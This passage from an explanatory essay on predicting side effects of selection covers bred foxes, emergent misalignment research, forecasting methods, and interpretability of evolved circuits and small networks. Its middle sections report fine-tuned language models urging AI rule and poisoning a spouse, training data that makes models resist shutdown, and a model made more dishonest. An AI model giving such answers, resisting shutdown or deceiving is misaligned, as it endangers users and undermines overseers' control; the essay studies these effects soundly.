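The second trait changes half as much as the first, although the breeder never looked at it. A breeder who knows the covariance can predict and prevent this change. Selecting against the second trait with a strength of 0.2 would keep it constant, but the first trait would then rise by only 0.3.

Side effects can therefore be predicted from measured covariances, even if nobody knows which genes are responsible. But G includes only traits that somebody thought to measure. Like heritability, it also changes under selection, so measurements of it become less reliable over many generations.

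### The tame foxes

The best-known example of correlated responses is an experiment that Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. He bred only the foxes from fur farms that were least afraid of people. Within about ten generations some of the foxes had white patches on their coats, and floppy ears and curled tails appeared later. Dogs and other domestic animals often have these traits. The usual interpretation is that selection for tameness alone produced them, which would mean that tameness covaries with coat pattern and ear shape.

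In 2019, Lord, Larson and colleagues challenged this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late 19th century. Some of the Canadian foxes were friendly or had white patches decades before Belyaev started. His foxes may therefore have carried the variants for white patches from the beginning.

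Tameness and white patches may still be genetically linked. But in a small breeding population, a variant can also become common by chance or because a few popular parents carry it, and with only one selected population we can't tell either of these from a genetic link. A better test would start several populations from the same foxes, select for tameness in half of them and breed the rest at random. If white patches spread in nearly all the tame populations and in few of the others, a genetic link would be the likely cause. Belyaev's experiment is still good evidence that selection can make foxes tame, since tameness was the trait he selected for.

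### Insecure code and harmful answers

A similar unexpected side effect appeared in language models in 2025. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained them further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that had a security flaw, and none of them mentioned the flaws.

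The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should rule the world, and when a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested poisoning him. It gave clearly harmful answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did.

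Several comparisons helped rule out simpler explanations. Models that the researchers had trained to comply with dangerous requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so losing the habit of refusing doesn't fully explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce it either. Insecure code also didn't produce it when the user's request explained that the code was for teaching or research. The answers in that dataset were identical to those in the harmful one, so a forecaster who read only the answers couldn't have told which dataset would cause the problem.

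Giordani argues that fine-tuning eroded the model's earlier safety training and let older behaviour return. In the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, one harmful answer was much less probable after safety training than before it, but fine-tuning on insecure code brought it back to about its original probability. OpenAI researchers suggest instead that models learn many kinds of character from their original training text and that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful one. Both accounts imply that the side effect depends on what the model learned earlier, so the new data alone may not be enough to predict it.

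Later results vary widely. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 27% to 35% of the time. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The models usually learned the intended task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm while keeping over 90% of task performance.

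Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation between a model's size and how much bad behaviour fine-tuning produced. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Their score divides the increase in a behaviour by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, and was near zero for control models trained on the same requests with harmless answers. Each combination of model and dataset used a single seed, so it's unclear how much another run would differ.

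They also compared their eight measures with the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. The models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no harmful answers to those questions, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical harmful-answer rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who asks only those questions can therefore miss a side effect or fail to distinguish two different ones.

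### Whether experts could have foreseen it

Betley told Quanta that the discovery was "totally accidental". His team had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. A model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment with human values at 40 out of 100, which led the researchers to ask it more questions. In *finding emergent misalignment*, Betley writes that the discovery took several steps, any of which could easily not have happened.

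Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) describes a pre-registered survey in which AI safety experts failed to predict the result. It says the researchers ran the survey before the experiments, which is unlikely if the discovery was accidental. They more likely surveyed the experts after seeing the first results but before publishing them. The account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence on its own.

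Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested experts more directly. They showed machine learning researchers small sets of ordinary-looking training examples and asked which of eight behaviours each set would cause, such as acting distressed, resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the 19th century. Many sets caused several of the behaviours, and any of them counted as a correct answer. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right in 86%.

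Both figures look less impressive against a better baseline than random guessing. About 67% of the sets made models resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the experts. When GPT-5.6 Sol didn't name the behaviour a set was built to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown". If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the experts were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. By this stricter measure, the model showed real skill and the experts showed a little. Experts would probably do better on typical data, because Ye and colleagues had searched for data whose effects are hard to foresee.

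The problem also occurs outside experiments. Ye and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that training Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of business-skills data had made it more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release.

### Estimating side effects from the data

In a 2025 paper on persona vectors, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to estimate such shifts before training. A persona vector is the direction in which a model's internal activity changes when its answers show a trait such as flattery. Researchers find it by comparing the average activity during answers that show the trait with the average during answers that don't. Before training the model on a new dataset, they can run it on that data and measure how far its activity moves in that direction. A large shift suggests that training on the data may strengthen the trait.

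This can work only if the direction keeps its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does, since persona vectors taken from early in pretraining still changed the same traits in the finished model. Similarly, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict its scores on them afterwards.

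Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a related method that needs no trait direction. They averaged a model's internal activity over the training examples, added the average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, and used its answers as the forecast. In one test, the training data looked harmless but had a hidden tendency to change the model's favourite animal, place or leader. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target:

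| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts were close. The third was in the right direction but far too low, and the fourth was in the wrong direction. The average error was about 41 percentage points, compared with 46 for predicting no change. Wang and colleagues also tried different strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, so these figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. A real forecast would have to set the strength before the outcome was known.

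Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran a larger test. They asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given fault, such as deception or flattery. Their forecasting program combines four numbers:

- how often the fault appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data push toward the fault
- how broadly the data push toward bad behaviour in general
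- how often the model already shows the fault

An AI system reads the data to produce the second and third numbers. A simple formula fitted to earlier runs then combines all four numbers into a probability.

They tested the program on datasets it had not seen and on five models more capable than those in the earlier runs. In 80% of comparisons between a case where the fault increased and one where it didn't, the program gave the first a higher probability. Chance would give 50%, and leading language models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 48% and 65%.

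The improvement is smaller when judged by the size of the errors. The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases. Someone who knew that and answered "22%" every time would have had an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the program. Chen and colleagues also measured faults with multiple-choice questions. Models trained without the examples the program marked as suspicious did better on these questions in most cases, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open conversation.

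### A counterpart to the covariance table

None of these methods measures directly how much one behaviour changes when another does, as G does for genetic traits. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) comes closer, though for a different intervention. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. The forecast for steering behaviour i is:

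predicted effect on behaviour j = (W × v) · r

Here v is the vector that steers behaviour i, W estimates what that vector becomes by a later layer, and r is the direction associated with behaviour j in that layer. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The researchers did this for 67 behaviours, using about 1,300 to 2,000 texts per model, without measuring the side effects they were trying to predict. A full G for 67 traits would contain 2,278 distinct numbers. But steering doesn't change the model's weights, so a table that predicts the side effects of steering may not predict those of training.

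For training itself, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relation between the behaviour that fine-tuning teaches and its side effects. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject, then measured how often the same behaviour appeared in other subjects. The two rates followed a line:

z(rate in the other subject) = a + b × z(rate in the training subject)

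The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 0.8. A model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time should give unsafe home-repair answers about 31% of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical answers is 84%, its rate for home repair should be about 62%.

The line was similar across models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to all but one model and used it to predict the remaining model's results, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for flattery. One model was a clear exception when trained on unsafe sports advice. Its slope for medical questions was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

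Like predicting a correlated response, making this forecast requires someone to have already measured the relation. It also requires the rate in the training subject, which nobody knows until the model has been trained. A developer could therefore use the forecast to decide which other subjects to check, but not to approve a dataset before training.

The results also suggest how to reduce the side effect. Changing the learning rate, the amount of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the same line, so reducing the side effect also reduced the trained behaviour. Adjusting only the last three layers changed the slope. For models given medical training and tested on home-repair questions, the slope was 0.37 when only the last three layers were adjusted and 0.63 when only the first three were. In breeding terms, adjusting only the last layers is like reducing the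 covariance between two traits instead of selecting less strongly. Flattery spread to other subjects about equally whichever layers were adjusted.

### Soares on correlates of the training signal

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects much more serious side effects in future AI. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he argues that AIs powerful enough to endanger the world will act as if they care about outcomes other than the ones their developers trained them to pursue. He expects them to care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". He compares this to people's taste in food. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people want tasty food rather than whatever food would best spread their genes, and they like ice cream frozen but not melted.

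Some critics reject the analogy. Pope does so because people learn their habits during their own lives. Others dispute what evolution selected for. In the reply *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that selection favoured particular traits, such as a taste for sugar, and that people do have those traits.

The networks that ate every other object fit Soares's argument best. They were rewarded for eating food, but they followed a pattern that happened to coincide with it. The researchers hadn't foreseen this pattern, and it stopped working when the order changed. The falling creatures and the empty list are a different kind of failure, because they did exactly what the criterion rewarded. They show that people can write a bad criterion, whereas Soares claims that a system may not pursue even a good one. The foxes slightly favour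 Sotala's side, since they did acquire the tameness that Belyaev selected for.

Emergent misalignment supports Soares in one respect, because training on code changed behaviour that the loss didn't measure. But the change wasn't especially weird or specific. The answers were recognizably harmful across many subjects, and later work found patterns in how such behaviour spreads. The models are also poor evidence of a system steadily pursuing its own goal, because they gave harmful answers only some of the time. Owain Evans, who leads the group that discovered emergent misalignment, calls them "not coherent".

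Soares's argument is hard to test because he doesn't say which correlates a system will pursue, so almost any mismatch could count in his favour. A fairer test would be to choose two goals that coincide during training, then separate them and see which one the system follows. Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment did something similar with rules instead of goals. Most of the larger networks learned the proper rule and a few learned the crude one, which suggests that networks don't always learn the wrong correlate. But even the larger networks were small and only rearranged sentences, whereas Soares is concerned with systems that can plan and act in the world.

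## Explaining a finished system and testing the explanation

Once a search has finished, researchers can measure the parts of the result, switch some of them off and see what changes. But because they already know how the result behaves, they can easily invent an explanation that fits this behaviour and is still wrong.

### Thompson's tone circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit directly on a chip, as he describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple components, or cells, whose functions and connections a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit.

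The circuit had to give a steady high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and a steady low voltage for the other. This would have been easy with a clock or with timing components outside the chip, but Thompson provided neither. A cell passes a signal on within about 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

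Thompson's computer started with 50 random circuits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Higher-scoring circuits left more offspring, with mutations and some recombination. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson and Layzell published an analysis in 1999 that explained most of the circuit, though people often retell the story as if nobody can explain how it works. The circuit was odd, with many feedback loops of a kind that digital designers avoid.

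The first step, which Thompson had begun in the original study, was to find out which cells mattered. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value (called clamping), and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet clamping them made the output less reliable.

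Thompson and Layzell then drew the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. The feedback loops could have made this misleading, but the diagram was useful. In some gates, a certain value on one input fixes the output regardless of the other input. An AND gate with a 0 on one input, for example, always outputs 0. Whenever the tone was in the high half of its cycle, a chain of gates fixed in this way broke every loop in two of the circuit's three parts, A and B, and both parts stopped changing within 20 nanoseconds. Part C was a loop that held the output steady.

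They found that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. A single pulse was enough to set the output, which went high after a short pulse and low after a long one, in each case within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. So the circuit was responding to how long the input had stayed high, which is 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. But according to the logic diagram, nothing in the circuit was changing while the input was high.

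They checked this by probing the chip. Its power consumption fell to the resting level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes disturbed the circuit or stopped it working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked. None of these signals showed activity during a pulse. A detector they built to catch very brief signals found none either.

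Next they simulated the circuit. The simulated circuit settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, as expected from the diagram, but never distinguished the tones. They then rebuilt the circuit from separate small chips with similar relative delays, and that version failed too. The timing therefore depended on some physical property of the original chip that neither version reproduced.

Finally, they went back through the evolutionary record to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input it didn't use. This was further evidence that the timing did not come from signals travelling around the loops.

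Part A of the final circuit oscillated in a similar way. Thompson and Layzell concluded that the length of a pulse affects the state part A starts in when the pulse ends. Parts B and C then turn the first 100 nanoseconds of its oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this later stage in simulation and found that it depends on the exact delays between A and the other parts. The grey cells lie on or next to the paths of the signals between these parts. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip, so these cells probably fine-tune the delays.

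They did not find out how the length of a pulse changes part A's starting state. They ruled out several possibilities, including heat from the circuit's own operation, and guessed that stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Each circuit's test lasted only five seconds, so evolution could have produced one that worked for hours and then failed. The researchers judged such failures highly unlikely because every high half-cycle resets all the gates to the same logic state. The reset prevents trouble from building up in the logic, but it can't erase the unidentified effect, because that effect carries the information about the pulse. If the effect drifted as the chip aged, the circuit could still fail. Heating or cooling the chip did shift the frequencies that the circuit separated.

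The circuit also depended less on one piece of silicon than the popular story suggests. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another scored within 0.1% of perfect. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four supposedly identical chips of a newer model, and it ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They had to use a newer model because the manufacturer had discontinued Thompson's, which also makes it harder to find the missing timing effect.

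### A network that adds on a clock face

Researchers can read every weight in a trained network and repeat any measurement exactly, with no unknown physical properties such as capacitance to account for. But they lack a description of the network's calculation that is shorter than the list of weights.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained how a small transformer performs modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Their clock had 113 numbers, and they trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

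The network places each number on a circle and represents it by two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It combines the coordinates of two numbers using rules from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The number 3 is at 90°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The rules give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1. The neighbouring answer, 2, gets 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

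With 113 numbers around a single circle, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 to separate the two reliably. The network avoids this by using several circles that step through the numbers at different rates. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. Moving up by one number means moving 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places around, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

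Nanda and colleagues changed the network to check whether it relied on the circles in its weights, since finding them there would not have shown this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy stayed the same.

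### A different algorithm with the same accuracy

A similar network may do the same sums differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the Clock and describe an alternative, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint.

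The Clock has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, and attention can do this. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Its weakness is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers is at the centre, where all the lines meet. On one circle, the Pizza's score for an answer c is:

|cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the correct answers get these scores:

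| Sum | Correct answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add on a clock with 59 numbers, a standard one and one whose attention was fixed at a constant. Both learned to add perfectly. When the researchers restricted the fixed-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular distances between the two numbers, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

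With one circle isolated, the Clock formula still accounted for about 75% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, but the Pizza formula accounted for 99%. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula might have taken the 75% as decent support for it.

Even these two algorithms don't cover every network that learns the task. Across the widths and attention settings that Zhong and colleagues tried, only about 34% of one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study.

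*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method. Someone who knows a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 can identify it among the numbers from 0 to 11. Each group of neurons in a Clock or Pizza network similarly narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and together the groups pick out one. This description and the more detailed one that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza can both be right, but only the more detailed one predicts that opposite numbers will cause trouble.

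A poor choice of tool can also make a network look harder to explain than it is. Earlier researchers used the same kind of frequency analysis that had worked for addition to study networks that multiply on a clock face. They found all the frequencies in use, so multiplication seemed to need a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that with a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, because the network turns multiplication into addition. For example, on a clock with seven numbers, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock because it is 5 more than 7.

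### Tracing circuits in language models

A language model has far more abilities than a network that adds, and the possible inputs are too many to list. Anthropic's researchers therefore developed a method that explains one response at a time, described in *Circuit Tracing*. It works roughly like this:

1. Train a substitute for some of the model's layers, called a transcoder, that imitates their output using features that are easier to interpret.
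2. Run a prompt through the model with the substitute in place, and record the features that become active. An "error node" stands for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each feature, error node and input word directly affects each later feature and the output.
4. Draw the results as a graph, then set chosen features to new values and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

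In March 2025 Anthropic applied the method to its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. One finding, according to Willison in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, was that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. In May Anthropic released software so that others could trace open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a package for this kind of analysis, lists both the error nodes and the tests in which a user changes features.

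Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were success cases. The figure describes one model and the prompts they chose, so it doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model. "Satisfying insight" was also their own judgment, whereas Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of their network's output a formula reproduced. Understanding the remaining prompts may require better tools. Whether selection makes some of this difficulty unavoidable is a separate question.

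A graph also applies to only one prompt. It may show how a model answered one question about geography, but the model may answer the next one differently. Someone who wants to explain an ability has to trace many prompts and include those where the tracing failed.

### Saphra on just-so stories

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who look only at the finished model are prone to just-so stories. The term comes from tales, such as how the leopard got its spots, that give a trait a purpose without any knowledge of how it arose. In her example, people once thought that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was a generous host, and learned only through evolutionary theory that the bird had been tricked.

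Some structures in a network may be like the human tailbone, useful at an earlier stage but not now. Others may be side effects that never had a function. In the 2025 Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra described image-classifying networks in which single neurons respond strongly to one type of picture, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, the network did better, so a neuron's strong response to one type of picture doesn't show that the network needs it.

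Zhong and colleagues may have found a similar leftover. Their fixed-attention network had three additional circles, which placed numbers close together if they were opposite each other on the main circles. The additional circles seemed to fix the Pizza's weakness, but on their own they gave only 16.7% accuracy, while the main three gave 99.7%. The researchers conjecture that the network formed the additional circles early to deal with opposite numbers, and that later training reduced their role. Checking earlier stages of training could test this.

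Saphra agrees that causal claims need interventions, such as switching a part off to see whether it matters, but she gives reasons not to rely on them alone. An intervention can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, where it may behave erratically. A neuron may also interact with many others. If switching it off makes the model bad at French, it might be a neuron for French, or it might do something more general that French depends on.

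Her remedy is to repeat the analysis on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. In one language model she cites, an internal structure formed just before the model began to improve quickly at difficult grammar. She also recommends comparing many runs with different seeds to see whether the structure and the ability occur together.

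Saphra had to apply this to her own work. Her group had found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into separate clusters, which generalized differently. This suggested that each run had become trapped in one type of solution, but one cluster could also have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to the better cluster.

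She accepts that some explanations don't need a history. Looking at the final model is enough to show that a neuron responds to a certain kind of word. A history is needed to support claims about why the neuron is there or what the model would do without it. Thompson and Layzell had used the same approach when they went back to the circuit's ancestor.

Nanda and colleagues' network also shows what a training history can add to an explanation. The network fitted its training data early but did badly on other pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when it suddenly improved, a delay researchers call grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they measured how much each earlier version of the network relied on it. The network had memorized its examples by epoch 1,400, then gradually built the trigonometric circuit until about epoch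 9,400, with no visible improvement on new pairs. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorized. Someone who saw only the accuracy would have dated the new mechanism thousands of epochs too late.

### Following features across checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through the training of two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They selected 32 of the 154 available checkpoints, ranging from before training began to step 143,000. They then trained a crosscoder, which describes the activity of all 32 checkpoints with one shared list of features and estimates how strong each feature is at each checkpoint.

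Some features, which responded to single words or word pieces, were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models had mainly learned the frequencies of words and word pairs. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous word formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help continue a repeated sequence formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

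More complex features tended to peak later, but the relation was weak. Another language model rated the complexity of 100 sampled features, and the correlation between its ratings and peak time was 0.31. Peak time therefore accounted for only about 10% of the variation in complexity.

They also looked at how the smaller model chooses the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed before those that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Which of three features for such phrases contributed most changed during training, so someone who examined a single checkpoint could have credited whichever contributed most at that point. Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted performance, while keeping only a few tens preserved most of it.

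These results come from one family of models on simple tasks, and the method can miss changes between checkpoints. Ge and colleagues say it is not yet known whether other models develop the same way.

### Developmental interpretability

A more ambitious programme aims to explain a network by piecing together the changes that produced it. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed looking for phase transitions, points in training where the network's internal structure changes abruptly. They want to detect each transition, find the weights involved, and work out how the new structure fits with existing structures. One hope is that developers could stop a training run when a dangerous ability starts to form.

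The proposal draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. In this theory, the solution that the data favour is, approximately, the one with the lowest value of:

n × loss + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 135 for the simple solution and 395 for the complex one, so the simple one is preferred. With 100,000 examples, they are about 10,058 and 5,576, so the complex one is preferred. The preference switches at about 8,100 examples, although each solution's loss and λ stay the same.

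This formula describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights as data accumulate, whereas gradient descent follows one path through those settings. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most of the sudden changes researchers see in training are transitions in the theory's sense, but say the relationship is unclear. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed the proposal, sees this as one of two key gaps in the theory. The other is what makes neural networks special compared with other models the theory applies to.

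When they published the proposal, Hoogland and colleagues had checked the connection in detail only in a very small artificial network. Daniel Murfet, one of the group, said that in their limited experience the learning coefficient indicated a transition earlier than performance did. Ge and colleagues cite later work, from 2024 and 2025, that made the coefficient practical to estimate in larger networks. This does not yet provide an explanation of a large model built up from its transitions.

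Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the programme could fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually, transitions might be too frequent to sort through, each transition might involve most of the network, or the resulting structures might not fit together into an overall account. Ge and colleagues' results are relevant to the first possibility, since some of their features appeared abruptly and others formed slowly, as Nanda and colleagues' circuit did.

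### Tests an explanation should pass

An explanation should predict what will happen when someone changes a particular part. A drop in performance is weak evidence by itself, because damaging almost any part of a working system may make it worse. Nanda and colleagues provided a useful comparison by showing that removing the frequencies that should be irrelevant under their explanation did not reduce performance. A precise prediction also specifies which answers will be wrong, as the Pizza account did for networks with only one circle.

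Unusual inputs can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions for ordinary inputs. Thompson's circuit might have responded to frequency or to pulse length. The two original tones differed in both, so they couldn't show which, but single pulses could because they have no frequency. If the circuit responded to pulse length, a 1 kHz signal that was high for only 50 microseconds in each cycle would produce the 10 kHz output. Longer lists similarly distinguished between explanations of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks.

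The hardest test of an explanation is to predict the result of a new training run, because the explanation must then account for why training produced a particular mechanism. If networks learn the Clock because attention lets them multiply, weakening attention should make the Pizza more common. Zhong and colleagues tested this by training many one-layer networks with different amounts of attention. Networks with little attention mostly learned the Pizza, and those with more mostly learned the Clock. In wider networks, it took more attention for the Clock to become the more common result. This resembles deriving a mechanism before training, except that the researchers had already found both candidates in finished networks.

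A new training run can also refute an explanation, as happened when the image classifiers improved without their selective neurons. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) instead tests an explanation by using it to try to speed up learning. If networks memorize first because they have too much freedom to find solutions without circles, removing that freedom should let them skip the memorizing stage. The researchers built this restriction into networks that add, and also tried it on multiplication to see whether learning would be faster there too.

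An explanation that passes one such test may fail others. Nanda and colleagues knew their circuit in great detail and found that their networks did not grok without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or a similar constraint. Yet they could not predict when in a run the sudden improvement would come. These tests are rarely possible for large language models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies seldom share checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.

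## Asking whether selection itself makes systems hard to understand

Nobody has explained how Thompson's tone circuit measures the length of a pulse, and Anthropic's researchers gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they traced. Better tools might help explain such cases, but Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, thinks many will remain unexplained, because a search that keeps whatever works will usually end with a process that has no short explanation. Other researchers have found that the way people run a search affects how easy its results are to understand, which would mean that people can at least partly control this.

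### Evolving a pattern that lasts 40 steps

Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* presents a very small model of evolution that uses cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells that all update together at each step. In the main version there are three colours, and a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The automaton's rule is a table that gives the outcome for each of the 27 possible cases. A white cell between two white cells always stays white, which leaves 26 outcomes to choose and about 2.5 trillion possible rules.

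The rule corresponds to a genome and the pattern it draws to an organism. Each run starts from one coloured cell and a rule that turns everything white. A mutation changes one outcome in the rule's table. Wolfram introduces the topic in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* with a version whose target is a pattern that lasts exactly 40 steps before all the cells are white. He discards any mutation that takes the lifetime further from 40 and continues from the others.

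The start of such a run could look like this, with 0 for white and 1 and 2 for the other colours:

| Mutation | Pattern at each step | Lifetime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, white | 1 | Starting rule |
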